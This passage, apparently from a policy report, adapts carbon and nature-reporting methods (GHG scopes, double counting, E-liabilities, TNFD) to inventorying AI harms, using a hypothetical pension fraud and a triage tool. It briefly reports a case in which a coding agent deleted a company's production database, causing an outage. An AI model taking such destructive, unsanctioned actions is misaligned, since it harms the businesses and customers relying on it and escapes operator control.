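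In *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, AusNCP, the Australian contact point for the OECD's business guidelines, calls the OECD's guidance the most comprehensive available on AI risk management. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, says it is disappointed that the final text leaves out many of AI's risks to people and the environment, but it still considers the guidance a useful resource.

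The three categories suit a harm report because a company can apply them without guessing what would have happened without its model. Whether a developer contributed depends on its own conduct, even if a close substitute for its model was available. In the fraud case, a developer that first learns of the fraud from the police is probably only directly linked to it. If it keeps serving the same accounts after a clear warning, it is contributing. An entry could give the full $9 million, name the developer's category with reasons, and list what the developer did after learning of the fraud.

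Companies will argue over whether they contributed to a harm or were only directly linked to it, because only a company that contributed has to help provide a remedy. A developer writing its own report will tend to say it was only directly linked. The categories also fit open-weight models less well, since a direct link normally depends on a business relationship, and it isn't clear that a developer has one with someone who downloads its model anonymously.

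### Responsibility from records and from intent

Two proposals from 2026 try to assign responsibility for AI harms more systematically. The first, *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), proposes that AI agents keep detailed records of what they do, so that others can compute who was responsible. It defines a company's causal contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus the probability if the company's relevant decisions were removed or neutralised. The company's responsibility is proportional to that contribution if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero if it couldn't. Institutions such as regulators and standards bodies take whatever remains, so that the shares add up to one.

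The fraud case exposes two difficulties with this formula. With dollar losses instead of probabilities, the but-for contributions are $6 million for the developer and $9 million for the application maker. If both companies could foresee the fraud and institutions are assigned no share, the developer's share is 40%. It falls to 10% if the application maker could have switched to the close substitute. But the paper says to hold other conditions fixed "where meaningful", which could mean assuming that the application maker can't switch models. The whole loss would then depend on the developer too, and each company's share would be 50%.

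The other difficulty is that the formula doesn't determine the institutions' share. It fixes only the ratio between the companies' shares and assigns the remainder to institutions. The conditions are met if the two companies take 40% and 60% and institutions take nothing, but also if the companies take 20% and 30% and institutions take 50%.

Hu and colleagues also tested software that monitors an agent's steps and predicts whether it will fail its task. On four benchmarks, it did much better than chance. In their worked example, a web-browsing agent makes a misdirected search about a quarter of the way through its task and later leaves for an outside search engine. They attribute the misdirected search to a developer who set no limits on an add-on's searches, and the later departure to a platform operator who didn't restrict where the agent could go. These are reasonable judgements, but a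 human has to make them because the record contains only the agent's actions. The example doesn't divide responsibility into numerical shares.

Better records would still be useful. In the PocketOS case, they could show what the agent had read before it acted, which token it used and whether any system prompted for confirmation. A report could include these facts without converting them into percentages of responsibility.

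In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) describes five layers of human decisions behind an AI system's output: the goal set for training, the training itself, deployment, the user's instructions, and oversight after release. Responsibility at each layer depends on how specific the person's intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. He compares a developer to the maker of a die, who intends every result if the die is made to always land on six but chooses only the odds if it is fair. On this view, the developer of a language model is responsible for the odds it built into the model.

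In the fraud case, the fraudsters had the most specific intention, since they wanted the pensioners' money. Next came the application maker, which chose its customers and safeguards, and then the developer, which shaped what the model would and wouldn't write. This order stays the same when a close substitute appears, which is an advantage over the but-for difference, but it doesn't show how large each party's share is. Hilbert acknowledges that proving each company's share remains difficult when one supplies data, another trains the model, a third fine-tunes it and a fourth deploys it.

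He points to the American Superfund law on polluted sites as a possible remedy. He describes it as making each contributing party liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to keep good records, because a company without them would struggle to reduce its share. Someone would also have to set the initial shares.

The PocketOS deletion fits the five layers only in part. Nobody intended to lose the database, so responsibility depends on what each company should have foreseen. Anthropic, Cursor and PocketOS each have a place in the layers, but Railway, which was outside the AI supply chain, does not.

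### What experts think

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts who should deal with AI's risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts considered 24 risks and rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

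Developers of general-purpose models received median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies received similar ratings for most of them. Experts considered users and the people affected by AI the most vulnerable, but rated them at most moderately responsible. One participant compared developers to social media platforms, arguing that individuals are responsible for sharing misinformation but that platforms are the best place to intervene.

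The study gives good evidence of where experts want action, but its ratings can't be used to divide a harm. The experts rated each actor separately, so a 5 for developers and a 5 for regulators doesn't mean that each is responsible for half the harm. They also rated responsibility for addressing future risks, whereas an inventory covers harms that have already happened. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a regulator could score highly because it has the duty and power to prevent a fraud, even if it did nothing to cause it.

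### The case for deployers

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that the regulated business that puts an AI system to use, such as a bank that uses an agent to handle payments, should remain primarily responsible. The bank understands best how it will use the agent, and so what could go wrong if the agent fails, while the developer knows the model's common failures. Intermediate firms that adapt the model know something about both its use and its failures, but often not enough about either.

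The researchers don't conclude that developers should escape responsibility. They argue that putting the whole burden on any one company would make it answer for things it can't know or control, and that regulators should also consider what suppliers contributed. Some failures arise from a combination of choices that were each reasonable. In those cases, a rule that assigns every dollar of harm to someone will assign responsibility where there may be no fault.

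Microsoft, which supplies AI to other businesses, funded the work of Reed and colleagues, who leave primary responsibility with those businesses. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the Delphi study, whose experts assigned responsibility first to developers and governments. The bank reviewed that study's design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, did not influence the results. Reed and colleagues take sole responsibility for their views.

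The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the experts were asked who should address whole classes of risk, while Reed and colleagues focus on particular regulated activities. For example, a developer is well placed to make its model refuse to write fraudulent messages for any customer, but only the application maker may notice that a new customer has uploaded a list of 40,000 pensioners.

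The practical problem is getting companies to share what they know with each other. Reed and colleagues describe a British rule that requires financial firms to make sure their outsourcing suppliers disclose developments that could materially affect the service. Suppliers responded by offering these firms special contract terms. A similar rule for AI would help, but confidentiality limits what suppliers will share, and customers can't easily ask about weaknesses they don't know about.

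Fine-tuning widens the gap. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) observes that a developer can't predict every modification that other firms will make to its model. It also cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. A software firm could do this with its customer-service chats and never notice, because the developer has the safety tests that would reveal the damage. If the developer hosts the fine-tuned version, it can run those tests before the firm's customers start using the model, and send the firm the results.

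## Double counting, and setting benefits against harms

Suppose the developer in the fraud case runs its model on computers it rents from a cloud host. If the developer, the application maker and the host each reported the full $9 million that the pensioners lost, their reports would add up to $27 million, even though none had made a mistake. GHG Protocol designed carbon accounts to overlap in the same way.

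### One tonne in four reports

The scope 3 standard, GHG Protocol's *Corporate Value Chain Accounting and Reporting Standard*, gives the example of an electrical appliance. The emissions from the power station that supplies it fall under scope 1 for the power company, scope 2 for the appliance's user, and scope 3 for both the manufacturer and the retailer. Each of the four can reduce these emissions in a different way. For instance, the power company can change its fuel, and the manufacturer can make the appliance more efficient. If only the power company had to report the emissions, the others would have less reason to reduce them.

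This overlap occurs between companies; within one company's inventory, each tonne should appear only once. The GHG Protocol also defines scopes 1 and 2 so that two companies don't report the same tonne in the same scope, though partners in a joint venture may still do so if they set their boundaries differently.

If the power station emits 100 tonnes a year to run one manufacturer's appliances, the four companies together report 400 tonnes. This is harmless when the manufacturer looks for its largest source of emissions or checks its progress towards its own target, because it uses only its own report. But an investor that added up the four reports would count every tonne four times. GHG Protocol tells readers not to add up companies' scope 3 emissions to find a region's total.

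Overlap is a bigger problem when reductions are worth money. If a new design halves the appliances' electricity use, all four inventories fall by 50 tonnes. If each company then sold credits for its 50 tonnes, buyers would hold credits for 200 tonnes, though emissions had fallen by only 50. To prevent this, GHG Protocol advises companies to agree by contract who owns a reduction that earns credit. If no credit is involved, a company can say that it is working with its partners to cut emissions. GHG Protocol's *Land Sector and Removals Standard and Guidance* (2026) also requires companies to avoid double counting between their scope 3 inventories and any credits they use from projects in their own value chains.

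A legal limit raises the same problem. If a government limited these four companies to 100 tonnes in total, their reports would add up to 400 tonnes, and the government would have to decide which company's tonnes to count.

Even if companies' reports count some of the same harms, an AI developer could use them to find out which uses of its models do the most harm. But neither a ministry calculating how much AI-assisted fraud had cost the country nor a court dividing damages among the companies could simply add the reports up.

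### Gillenwater's criticism

Michael Gillenwater, a co-founder of the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, thinks scope 3 totals mislead people even when nobody trades or taxes them. In *Myth busting* (2024), he criticises the common claim that scope 3 accounts for most corporate emissions, which people often support with CDP's average of 75%. He calls the comparison meaningless because many companies report the same tonne in scope 3, but only one reports it in scope 1. Scope 3 also combines emissions from different years. A boiler maker reports the lifetime emissions it expects from this year's boilers, but only one year of its employees' commuting. Gillenwater asks why it doesn't count commuting over an employee's whole time at the company.

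The World Resources Institute (WRI), which co-founded GHG Protocol, argues in *E-Ledgers vs. GHG Protocol Approaches to Emissions Reporting* that whether double counting matters depends on how people use the information. WRI calls the overlap one of the protocol's greatest strengths, because it encourages companies to reduce emissions anywhere in the value chain.

This answers only the first half of the criticism. Other companies' reports don't distort a boiler maker's view of its own emissions, but mixing years can. The firm that sells 1,000 boilers a year would report 30,000 tonnes every year. After 15 years of steady sales, that matches what all its boilers in use emit in a year, but in its first year of business they would have emitted at most 2,000 tonnes. AI developers are growing quickly, so a lifetime method would also overstate their harms for a given year, which is another reason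 to report harms in the year they occur.

Gillenwater still sees value in using scope 3 estimates to find hot spots. His deeper objection is that scope 3 treats influence as responsibility. He argues that making everyone in a value chain responsible for everything "effectively assigns no one responsibility for anything". The three companies in the fraud case could each report $9 million and wait for the others to act. Readers would notice this more easily if each company also had to state what it had done about the fraud.

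### Dividing the total along the chain

One remedy is to give each company part of the total, so that the parts add up correctly. Lenzen, Murray and colleagues (2007), in *Shared producer and consumer responsibility*, developed a formula for this, building on Gallego and Lenzen, in *A consistent input-output formulation of shared producer and consumer responsibility*. Their example is a jar of food, and they measure its ecological footprint in hectares of land. Each company adds its own footprint to whatever its supplier has passed on, keeps a share of the sum and passes on the rest:

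amount kept = share kept × (amount received + own footprint)

With a share of 50%, the sand mine keeps 4 of its 8 hectares and passes 4 to the glass maker. The glass maker adds 0.4 of its own, then keeps 2.2 and passes on 2.2. The final consumer receives whatever is left.

| | Own footprint (ha) | Own plus everything upstream | Keeping 50% | Keeping a share based on value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
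| Sand mine | 8.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Glass maker | 0.4 | 8.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Container maker | 0.2 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Food manufacturer | 0.2 | 8.8 | 0.7 | 0.74 |
| Consumer | 0 | 8.8 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Total | 8.8 | 42.6 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The fixed 50% share has a flaw. If an agent buys the food and resells it unchanged, the agent keeps half of the last 0.7 hectares, and the consumer's figure falls to 0.35. The results therefore depend on how many companies the chain is divided into, even when nothing about the production has changed. Lenzen and colleagues therefore base the share on the value each company adds:

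share kept = value added ÷ net output

Net output is what the company sells outside its own industry. The food manufacturer adds $14 million of value to produce $22 million of food, so it keeps 64%. An agent that adds no value keeps nothing, and the consumer's figure stays at 0.42 hectares however many such agents there are.

Lenzen and colleagues use value added as a rough measure of a company's control over the product, but it would be a poor measure in AI. Since the fraud happens at the far end of the chain, the calculation would have to start with the application maker and work back through its suppliers. If the application maker paid a fifth of its revenue to the developer, and the developer paid half of that to the cloud host, the developer and the host would each report $0.9 million. Yet the developer trained the model and could change it, while the host might never have seen a request.

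Caro, Corbett and colleagues (2013), in *Double Counting in Supply Chain Carbon Footprinting*, raise a more basic objection. They modelled supply chains in which several firms can influence the same emissions and each pays a charge on the emissions allocated to it. They found that to get firms to make the best level of effort, the regulator has to allocate more emissions in total than there are, even if the charge per tonne equals the true cost to society. To see why, suppose the developer in the fraud case could build a filter for $1 million that would prevent $4 million of fraud. It would build the filter if it had to pay for all the losses, but not if it had to pay for only 20% of them, because the filter would then save it just $0.8 million. A developer that cared about its published figure would face a similar choice, even though a report imposes no charge.

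### Passing a liability from seller to buyer

In *Accounting for Climate Change* (2021), Robert Kaplan of Harvard and Karthik Ramanna of Oxford propose a different remedy. They call scope 3 the "fatal flaw" in emissions reporting and suggest replacing it with a system of E-liabilities, which are emissions that companies record much as they record the cost of their stock.

Their example follows the steel in a car door. An Australian mining company measures its direct emissions and assigns them to each tonne of ore and coal. When it hands these over to a shipping company, it moves the E-liability from its own books to the shipping company's. The shipping company adds the emissions from its fuel, and if it delivers 38% of the iron ore to a Welsh steel producer, it passes on 38% of the liability attached to the ore. The steel producer, the railway and the door maker each do the same, until the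 buyer of the car receives a statement of all the emissions from making it. If the ore for a batch of doors carried 10 tonnes of emissions, shipping added 2 and steelmaking added 20, the railway would receive 32 tonnes, and no other company would still have them on its books.

*E-ledgers Carbon Accounting* (Kaplan and Ramanna, 2025) describes a later version of the system, which transfers the liability for consumer goods to an account for the city or country where the consumer buys them. Auditors check how each company measures its emissions, how it divides them among its products and what it transfers to customers. Kaplan and Ramanna co-founded a non-profit that promotes the system, though they say it has not paid them.

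Gillenwater (2024), in *E-liabilities*, calls the system brittle because it depends on nearly every supplier taking part. He also expects companies to assign more of their liabilities to customers who don't care about climate change, or to pass them to a shell company and then close it down. Kaplan and Ramanna think the system limits such manipulation, because a company that passed on too little would see its own balance grow, and buyers would resist taking on too much. The second check fails if the buyer doesn't care about climate change. Early trials also had large gaps. According to WRI, the figures in a case study of a tyre company covered only four of 200 raw materials.

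For AI, the main problem is that the liability moves from seller to buyer. The fraud happens after the developer has sold access to its model, so there is nothing to pass on at the time of sale, and the developer's account would show no fraud. Kaplan and Ramanna leave out most downstream emissions because companies don't generally dictate how customers use their products. That reason is weak for a hosted model, because the developer still controls it.

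WRI describes a partial exception that Kaplan and Ramanna added later. For some consumer products that need energy to run, companies would disclose emissions per product instead of a total. A developer could similarly publish the number of fraudulent conversations per million requests. Readers would be less likely to add up rates from different companies, but they would still need the total number of requests to work out how much fraud there was.

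### Counting an AI harm once

AI harms can be counted more than once in other ways too. If an application uses one developer's model to sort addresses and another's to write the messages, both developers may report the fraud. If one firm fine-tunes an open-weight model and a second firm fine-tunes the result, three companies could report the same harm. Incident databases can also duplicate each other's entries. The PocketOS deletion is in the OECD's monitor, and another database might list it under a different title and date. One editor might describe a rogue coding agent and another a 30-hour outage at a booking firm, so a search for similar headlines could miss the duplicate.

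A shared event identifier would make it possible to add up recorded harms without first dividing them. It could work as follows:

1. The first company or database to record an event registers it, giving the date, the type of harm and the estimated loss, and receives a number.
2. It sends the number to the other companies involved.
3. Each company reports the harm in full and puts the number beside its entry.
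4. Anyone calculating a total groups the entries by number and counts each event once.

In the fraud case, three entries for the $9 million loss with the same incident number would count once, as $9 million. Whoever calculated the total wouldn't need to know whether the developer's share was $1.8 million or $3 million. If the developer reported a loss of $7 million and the application maker reported $9 million, the total could include that range until someone found out which figure was right. Computer security has a similar system, CVE, which gives each publicly known software flaw a number that companies and databases can cite.

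The registry would need rules about what counts as one event. One database might treat a year of fraud by the same group as a single event, while another might have a separate entry for each pensioner defrauded. The registry could let users mark one event as part of another. Companies would have the same legal reasons to stay silent as deployers who are asked for annual reports, and if the registry kept company names confidential, its work would be harder for outsiders to check.

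Identifiers also don't work for estimates. A developer that finds six fraudulent conversations in a sample and estimates 150,000 for the year can register only the six. A statistician adding up estimates would do better to use reports from only one kind of company, much as a country can add up direct emissions and ignore scope 3. Companies that run the models would be a reasonable choice, because most requests run in only one place. The total would still count a fraud twice if the fraudster used two models, and it would miss harm done with open-weight models that people run on their own machines.

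### Avoided emissions and claimed benefits

A developer might also want to subtract the good its models do from the harm. Companies make a similar claim about carbon when they sell a product that replaces a more polluting one. Suppose the LED bulbs a firm sells will cause 1,000 tonnes of emissions in use, and old-style bulbs would have caused 6,000. The firm could claim it avoided 5,000 tonnes. If it subtracted those from its emissions inventory, it would report minus 4,000 tonnes for the bulbs, as though they had removed carbon dioxide from the air.

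The GHG Protocol doesn't allow this. Companies may publish avoided emissions, but only separately from their inventory and with an explanation of the method. Avoided emissions depend on a baseline, which is an assumption about what would have happened without the product. If the customers would otherwise have bought a rival's LED bulbs, the firm has avoided almost nothing. A company could also calculate avoided emissions only for its best products. And the firms that make the components, assemble the bulbs and sell them could each claim the same 5,000 tonnes. Real improvements still appear in the inventory. If the firm's next bulbs use half as much electricity, its reported emissions from bulbs fall.

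Companies still want credit for such products. In 2023 the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, GHG Protocol's other founder, published guidance on calculating avoided emissions. *WBCSD publishes new guidance on avoided emissions* (Davies, Green and Bee, 2023) describes the guidance as part of an effort to make claims about avoided emissions credible. Under a draft in GHG Protocol's *Actions and Market Instruments Phase 1 Progress Update* (2025), companies would report the effects of their actions in a statement separate from the physical inventory.

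AI developers have a weaker case for subtracting benefits from harms than the bulb maker. Suppose the model behind the $9 million fraud also helps banks stop suspicious payments, which saves their customers $12 million. The developer would report a net harm of minus $3 million and appear to have reduced fraud, but the pensioners would still have lost $9 million. A tonne of carbon dioxide avoided in one place can make up for a tonne emitted elsewhere, because both affect the same atmosphere, but the money saved by the banks' customers doesn't compensate the pensioners. If use of the model doubled, and both figures doubled too, the developer's net figure would improve to minus $6 million while pensioners lost $18 million.

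A developer could reply that governments regularly weigh gains for some people against losses for others, for example when they approve a vaccine that harms a few of the people who take it. It could add that a report listing only harms would make a useful product look bad. Both points are fair, and they are reasons to publish the benefits alongside the harms, stating the baseline and who gained. A government deciding whether to restrict the model would need separate figures for harms and benefits, which it couldn't work out from the net figure. The net figure also wouldn't show how many people might be owed compensation.

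Subtracting harms from benefits is easier to defend when the same person gains and loses in the same unit. If an AI tax adviser saves someone £500 and then makes a mistake that costs them £200, they are £300 better off. Few cases are this simple. PocketOS may have saved a lot of programming time with its coding agent before the agent deleted the database, but the rental customers left waiting did not benefit from that saving.

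A refund is different from a claimed benefit because it goes to the person who suffered the loss. If the banks returned $2 million to the pensioners, the developer could report a loss of $9 million, of which victims had recovered $2 million. The developer should not reduce its reported harm to reflect frauds that its safeguards blocked. If fraudsters made 1,000 attempts with its model and the safeguards stopped 900, it could publish those figures as evidence that the safeguards work, but it should still report all the harm the other 100 caused.

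## Reporting impacts that share no common unit: the nature-related model

The pensioners in the fraud case all lost money, so a total of $9 million made sense. If the same model had also exposed medical records and delayed a patient's treatment, nobody could have added the three harms together. Carbon accountants had a milder form of this problem because they had to add up several gases, and they solved it by agreeing on a conversion table. Companies that report damage to nature have no such table, so their reporting is a better guide for reporting AI harms.

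### How different gases become one number

Accountants convert each gas with a factor called its global warming potential:

carbon dioxide equivalent = sum over all gases of (tonnes emitted × global warming potential)

The factor is the heat that a tonne of the gas traps over a chosen period, divided by the heat that a tonne of carbon dioxide traps in that time. Over 100 years, methane's factor is about 28. A dairy company that emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 100 tonnes of methane therefore reports 3,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

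Adding the gases is reasonable because they all warm the same atmosphere, but the 100-year period is a choice. Most methane breaks down within a couple of decades, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. Over 20 years, methane's factor is about 80 and the dairy's total is 9,000 tonnes. Which total to use depends on how much people care about warming in the next 20 years compared with later, and physics can't determine that. The unit also doesn't reflect who suffers from the warming. Companies can add up their emissions because governments and accountants accept the same convention, including its value judgements.

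Damage to a wetland is hard to compare with damage to a fishery. A wetland above a town may soak up floodwater, filter drinking water and shelter migrating birds, while a fishery feeds the villages around a bay. Nobody can say how many hectares of drained wetland equal a tonne of lost catch, and restoring the wetland would not bring back the fish. Even two wetlands of the same size aren't interchangeable, because draining one may flood a town and draining the other may not. Economists can put a price on both kinds of damage, for instance from the cost of a flood wall and the market price of fish. But prices give more weight to damage near expensive houses, and little to the loss of fish that villagers eat rather than sell.

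### TNFD's 14 disclosures

*Recommendations of the Taskforce on Nature-related Financial Disclosures* (2023) sets out 14 disclosures under four headings taken from an earlier climate framework.

| Heading | What the company discloses |
|---|---|
| Governance | The board's oversight; management's role; human rights policies and engagement with Indigenous Peoples, local communities and others affected |
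| Strategy | The dependencies, impacts, risks and opportunities it has found; their effect on its business and plans; how its strategy would hold up in different scenarios; its priority locations |
| Risk and impact management | How it finds and ranks these issues in its own operations; how it does so in its value chain; how it manages them; how this fits into its general risk management |
| Metrics and targets | Metrics for risks and opportunities; metrics for dependencies and impacts; targets and progress |

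The law firm Linklaters points out that TNFD added three disclosures specific to nature, covering locations, the value chain and engagement with affected people. All three would be useful in a report on AI harms, which also depend on where a product is used and by whom.

TNFD also offers a method for gathering the information, called LEAP (locate, evaluate, assess, prepare). A company first locates the places where its operations and suppliers interact with nature, and picks out those where its impact may be large or where nature is fragile. It then evaluates what it depends on in each place and what damage it does there. Next, it assesses the risks and opportunities for its business. Finally, it prepares a response and decides what to publish.

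The Japanese drinks company Kirin tried LEAP early, in its Environmental Report 2022, when TNFD had published only a draft. For the first step, it chose the tea-growing areas of Sri Lanka because one of its main bottled teas relies on leaves from there. It then looked at what the farms depend on, such as healthy soil and clean water, and at how farming can damage both. The risk to Kirin was losing a supply of leaves that it would struggle to replace. Its response included protecting water sources on the farms and helping farms obtain environmental certification, which it had done since 2013. The number of certified farms is easy to report but doesn't measure changes in the streams' water quality.

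### Pressures and the state of nature

TNFD separates pressures on nature from the resulting changes in the state of nature. Fertiliser that washes off a tea farm is a pressure, and a drop in the number of fish in a nearby stream is a change in the state of nature. The farm can estimate the pressure from how much fertiliser it buys. But the number of fish also depends on the neighbours' fertiliser, the weather and how many people fish there, so one company is rarely responsible for the whole change.

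The framework's metrics mostly cover pressures on nature. Clifford Chance's *Taskforce on Nature-related Financial Disclosures (TNFD) Recommendations Published* (2023) describes 14 core indicators, which are separate from the 14 disclosures. TNFD chose them partly because they matter in most sectors and cover the main causes of change in nature. Nine concern dependencies and impacts, such as the area of land a company uses, the wastewater it discharges and the water it takes from dry regions. The other five express risks and opportunities in money, such as the value of assets that a drought could damage. A company that leaves out a core indicator should explain why.

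In 2023, TNFD included only a placeholder for the state of nature itself, because experts had not agreed on a measure. They may be getting closer to agreement. The Nature Positive Initiative released a set of indicators for this purpose on 13 October 2026, according to Nature Positive's *Landmark State of Nature Indicators and Metrics launched*.

TNFD expects companies to look beyond their own sites, but asks for locations in the value chain only where possible. Downstream impacts are especially hard to trace. Suppose a fertiliser maker sells to 10,000 farms through distributors, and an algal bloom then damages a lake. The maker knows how many tonnes each distributor bought, but perhaps not which farms drain into the lake. Rival brands and a sewage works may also have contributed. The maker could still report how much fertiliser it sold in the region and, in a separate entry, describe the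 state of the lake without claiming to know its share of the damage. An AI developer in a similar position could do the same.

### What nature reports contain in practice

According to the IFRS Foundation's July 2026 staff paper, *Overview of the likely effects of the proposed Practice Statement*, more than 800 organisations have reported in line with TNFD's recommendations and over 730 have committed to adopt them. The figures look much weaker where reporting isn't part of a company's routine. Eco-Business' *Only one in 10 South Korean listed firms discloses nature-related risks* covers a study of companies in the country's main share index, which found that most of those that did report gave little measurable information.

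The staff paper describes a similar weakness more widely. Investors complained that nature disclosures are mainly qualitative, hard to compare and full of gaps, so investors buy data from several providers and rely on estimates. The paper also cites an analysis of 1,300 reports that mention the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). Most gave some information about location, but it ranged from assessments of natural disasters at particular sites to general commitments. Companies found it easier to describe their impacts and dependencies than to turn them into specific, quantified risks.

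Many reports also skip the harder disclosures. In *Nature Scenario Analysis in Practice*, Ciftci and Pollard (2026) found a scenario analysis for nature in only 127 of 478 TNFD reports published between March 2022 and June 2026. Some of the earliest reports came out before TNFD had finished its recommendations, which may account for part of the gap. They then studied 29 of the stronger examples in detail. Even so, they saw too many companies restating existing goals, as if they had repurposed old activities to meet a new reporting requirement. They also found that companies often lack staff who can find and interpret the data needed for detailed analysis by location, and that the data itself may no longer be the main obstacle.

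In a 2025 survey that the IFRS Foundation's staff cite, 35% of companies using the framework spent less than $50,000 a year on nature reporting, and about 10% spent more than $250,000.

### The dispute over single-number footprints

Some analysts want a biodiversity footprint that plays the same role as carbon dioxide equivalent. A common version uses mean species abundance, which compares the plants and animals living in a place with those that would live there if people had left it alone. A score of 1 means an undisturbed ecosystem and 0 means none of the original species remain. The footprint is the area affected multiplied by the fall in the score.

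Suppose a company clears part of an old forest, and the score over 10 square kilometres falls from 0.9 to 0.4. A second company puts more cattle on 50 square kilometres of pasture, and the score there falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Both companies have a footprint of 5. But the forest may have been the only home of a species of frog, and no improvement to the pasture could bring the species back.

Supporters of these footprints point out that a bank with loans to 3,000 companies can't study every forest and pasture those companies affect, but can use a rough score to decide where to look first. Many footprint tools calculate the score from a company's pressures on nature and the average relationships between those pressures and species, so they need little field data. Because these tools rely on averages, the score may not change when a farmer replants hedges and brings back birds.

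Critics think the number makes impacts look interchangeable when they are not. Ciftci and Pollard note that ecological change has many dimensions and differs from place to place, which makes it hard to reduce to one metric. Vanessa Hodge of the consultancy Mercer raises a similar concern in the pensions magazine IPE, noting that most climate metrics are based on carbon, whereas nature has many different metrics. The footprint seems useful for a first search but unsuitable for deciding whether an improvement in one place makes up for damage in another. A single "AI harm score" would have the same limits, and there would be nothing like species counts to base it on.

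### Where the standards board stands

The ISSB, part of the IFRS Foundation, writes standards for reporting to investors. Its general standard, IFRS S1, covers all sustainability-related risks and opportunities that could affect a company's prospects, and IFRS S2 covers climate. The board plans to build its nature rules on TNFD's recommendations, metrics and LEAP method, according to Accounting Today's *ISSB to take over work of TNFD on nature-related financial disclosures*. BDO's *ISSB to advance nature-related disclosure standards using TNFD framework* reports that TNFD planned to finish its technical work by the third quarter of 2026 and then pause.

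For now, the ISSB has proposed a practice statement rather than a new standard. Companies may choose whether to use it, unless their governments make it compulsory. In June, ISSB vice-chair Sue Lloyd said this would avoid overloading companies that are still implementing the first two standards, and that the board could still develop a nature standard later (IFRS Foundation, 2026). But IFRS S1 already requires companies to disclose nature-related information when it is material, as the board's chair, Emmanuel Faber, stressed in ESG Today's *ISSB Decides to Develop Non-Mandatory Nature-Related Reporting Requirements*.

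The ISSB published its draft practice statement on nature in October 2026 and will take comments until 19 February 2027, according to the IFRS Foundation. It will then decide whether to keep the draft as a practice statement or issue the requirements in another form.

According to the accounting firm KPMG, the draft would ask companies to consider how precisely to describe each location, and they might have to report by site instead of by country. They would use scenarios to test their strategy, and quantify how much of their business is exposed to nature-related risks, both as an amount and as a share of the whole. A company that claims to follow the practice statement would have to meet all of its requirements. Because the draft is meant for investors, it covers damage to nature only where that damage could affect the company's prospects. A company whose factory ruined a wetland might have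 nothing to report if the damage had no consequences for its business, so a harm inventory would need a wider test for what to include.

### Settings in place of locations

In an AI report, the setting in which people use a model can take the place of location. The setting includes the sector, the population affected and the stakes, meaning how badly a mistake could harm someone. Misreading one message in a thousand is a minor nuisance when a model suggests recipes but dangerous when it sorts emergency calls.

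TNFD's distinction between pressure and state also has a close counterpart for AI models. The table's example is medical triage, which means deciding how urgently each patient needs care.

| Nature report | AI harm report | Example from triage |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Setting | Rural clinics at night, with patients who may be seriously ill |
| Pressure | Exposure | Number of patients whose urgency the model has rated |
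| Response | Safeguards | A nurse checks the rating |
| State of nature | Observed harm | Patients who got worse because they waited too long |

A developer should report exposure, safeguards and observed harm separately, because none of them can substitute for another. If a developer knows of no injuries among 2 million patients, its model may be safe, or the hospitals may not have looked for injuries. A nurse who reviews every rating may catch most mistakes, or may approve whatever rating the model gives. With all three entries, readers can at least see which explanation needs checking.

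The report should also keep privacy loss, injury and fraud in separate rows. Within a row, the developer could still add up entries that share a unit, such as dollars lost to fraud. It could total injuries too, as long as it counted deaths and bruises separately.

TNFD's framework gives equal weight to how a company depends on nature and to the damage it does, because a drinks maker, for example, cannot operate without clean water. The focus on dependence is less useful for reporting AI harms. A developer depends on its users' trust in a loosely similar way, but readers would learn little about harm from a description of that dependence.

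### The Partnership on AI's draft recommendations

Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft released in July for testing, already applies much of this structure to AI. It adds guidance on AI to the standards that companies use for sustainability reports, instead of creating a new standard. These include the standards of the ISSB, the European Union and the Global Reporting Initiative, none of which has a topic standard for AI. In *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI*, Partnership on AI explains that nearly all of the world's 250 largest companies already report on their sustainability impacts, so it thinks they need help applying existing standards more than they need another one.

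The draft has ten disclosures in four parts, with almost the same headings as TNFD's:

- Governance covers the board's oversight and management's role.
- Strategy covers the risks and opportunities that AI creates for the company, its effects on people, society and the environment, and the views of those affected.
- Impact, risk and opportunity management covers how the company finds and ranks these matters, and what it does about them.
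- Metrics and targets covers the measures it uses, its goals and how it checks whether its approach is working.

A company can rank harms by severity, which has three parts: scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how widespread it is), and remediability (whether people or the environment can return to their earlier state). The company may also consider how likely the harm is. This test needs no common unit, but it doesn't always produce a ranking. For example, the draft gives no weights for comparing a leak of 10,000 email addresses, which is wider in scope, with one wrongful arrest, which is greater in scale.

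The draft covers the whole value chain, and its questions about downstream customers are more specific than most of its others. A company answering them reports whether its customers use AI in high-risk ways, such as for employment decisions or mental health advice, and what percentage of its revenue comes from such uses. It also reports whether it restricts uses or sales beyond what the law and industry standards require, and how contracts divide liability along the chain. The company should also explain how it assesses risks from customers and users, which of those risks it can reduce itself, and what leverage it has over the rest.

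A developer could answer most of these questions without knowing about any particular injury, so they are a realistic place to start. The revenue question misses free open-weight models, though, since their developer could truthfully answer 0%. The number of people affected would be a better measure, even as a rough range.

### A triage tool, step by step

Suppose a software firm builds a triage tool on a developer's hosted model, and hospitals and clinics use the tool for 2 million patients a year. It reads a patient's description of their symptoms and rates the case as emergency, same-day or routine.

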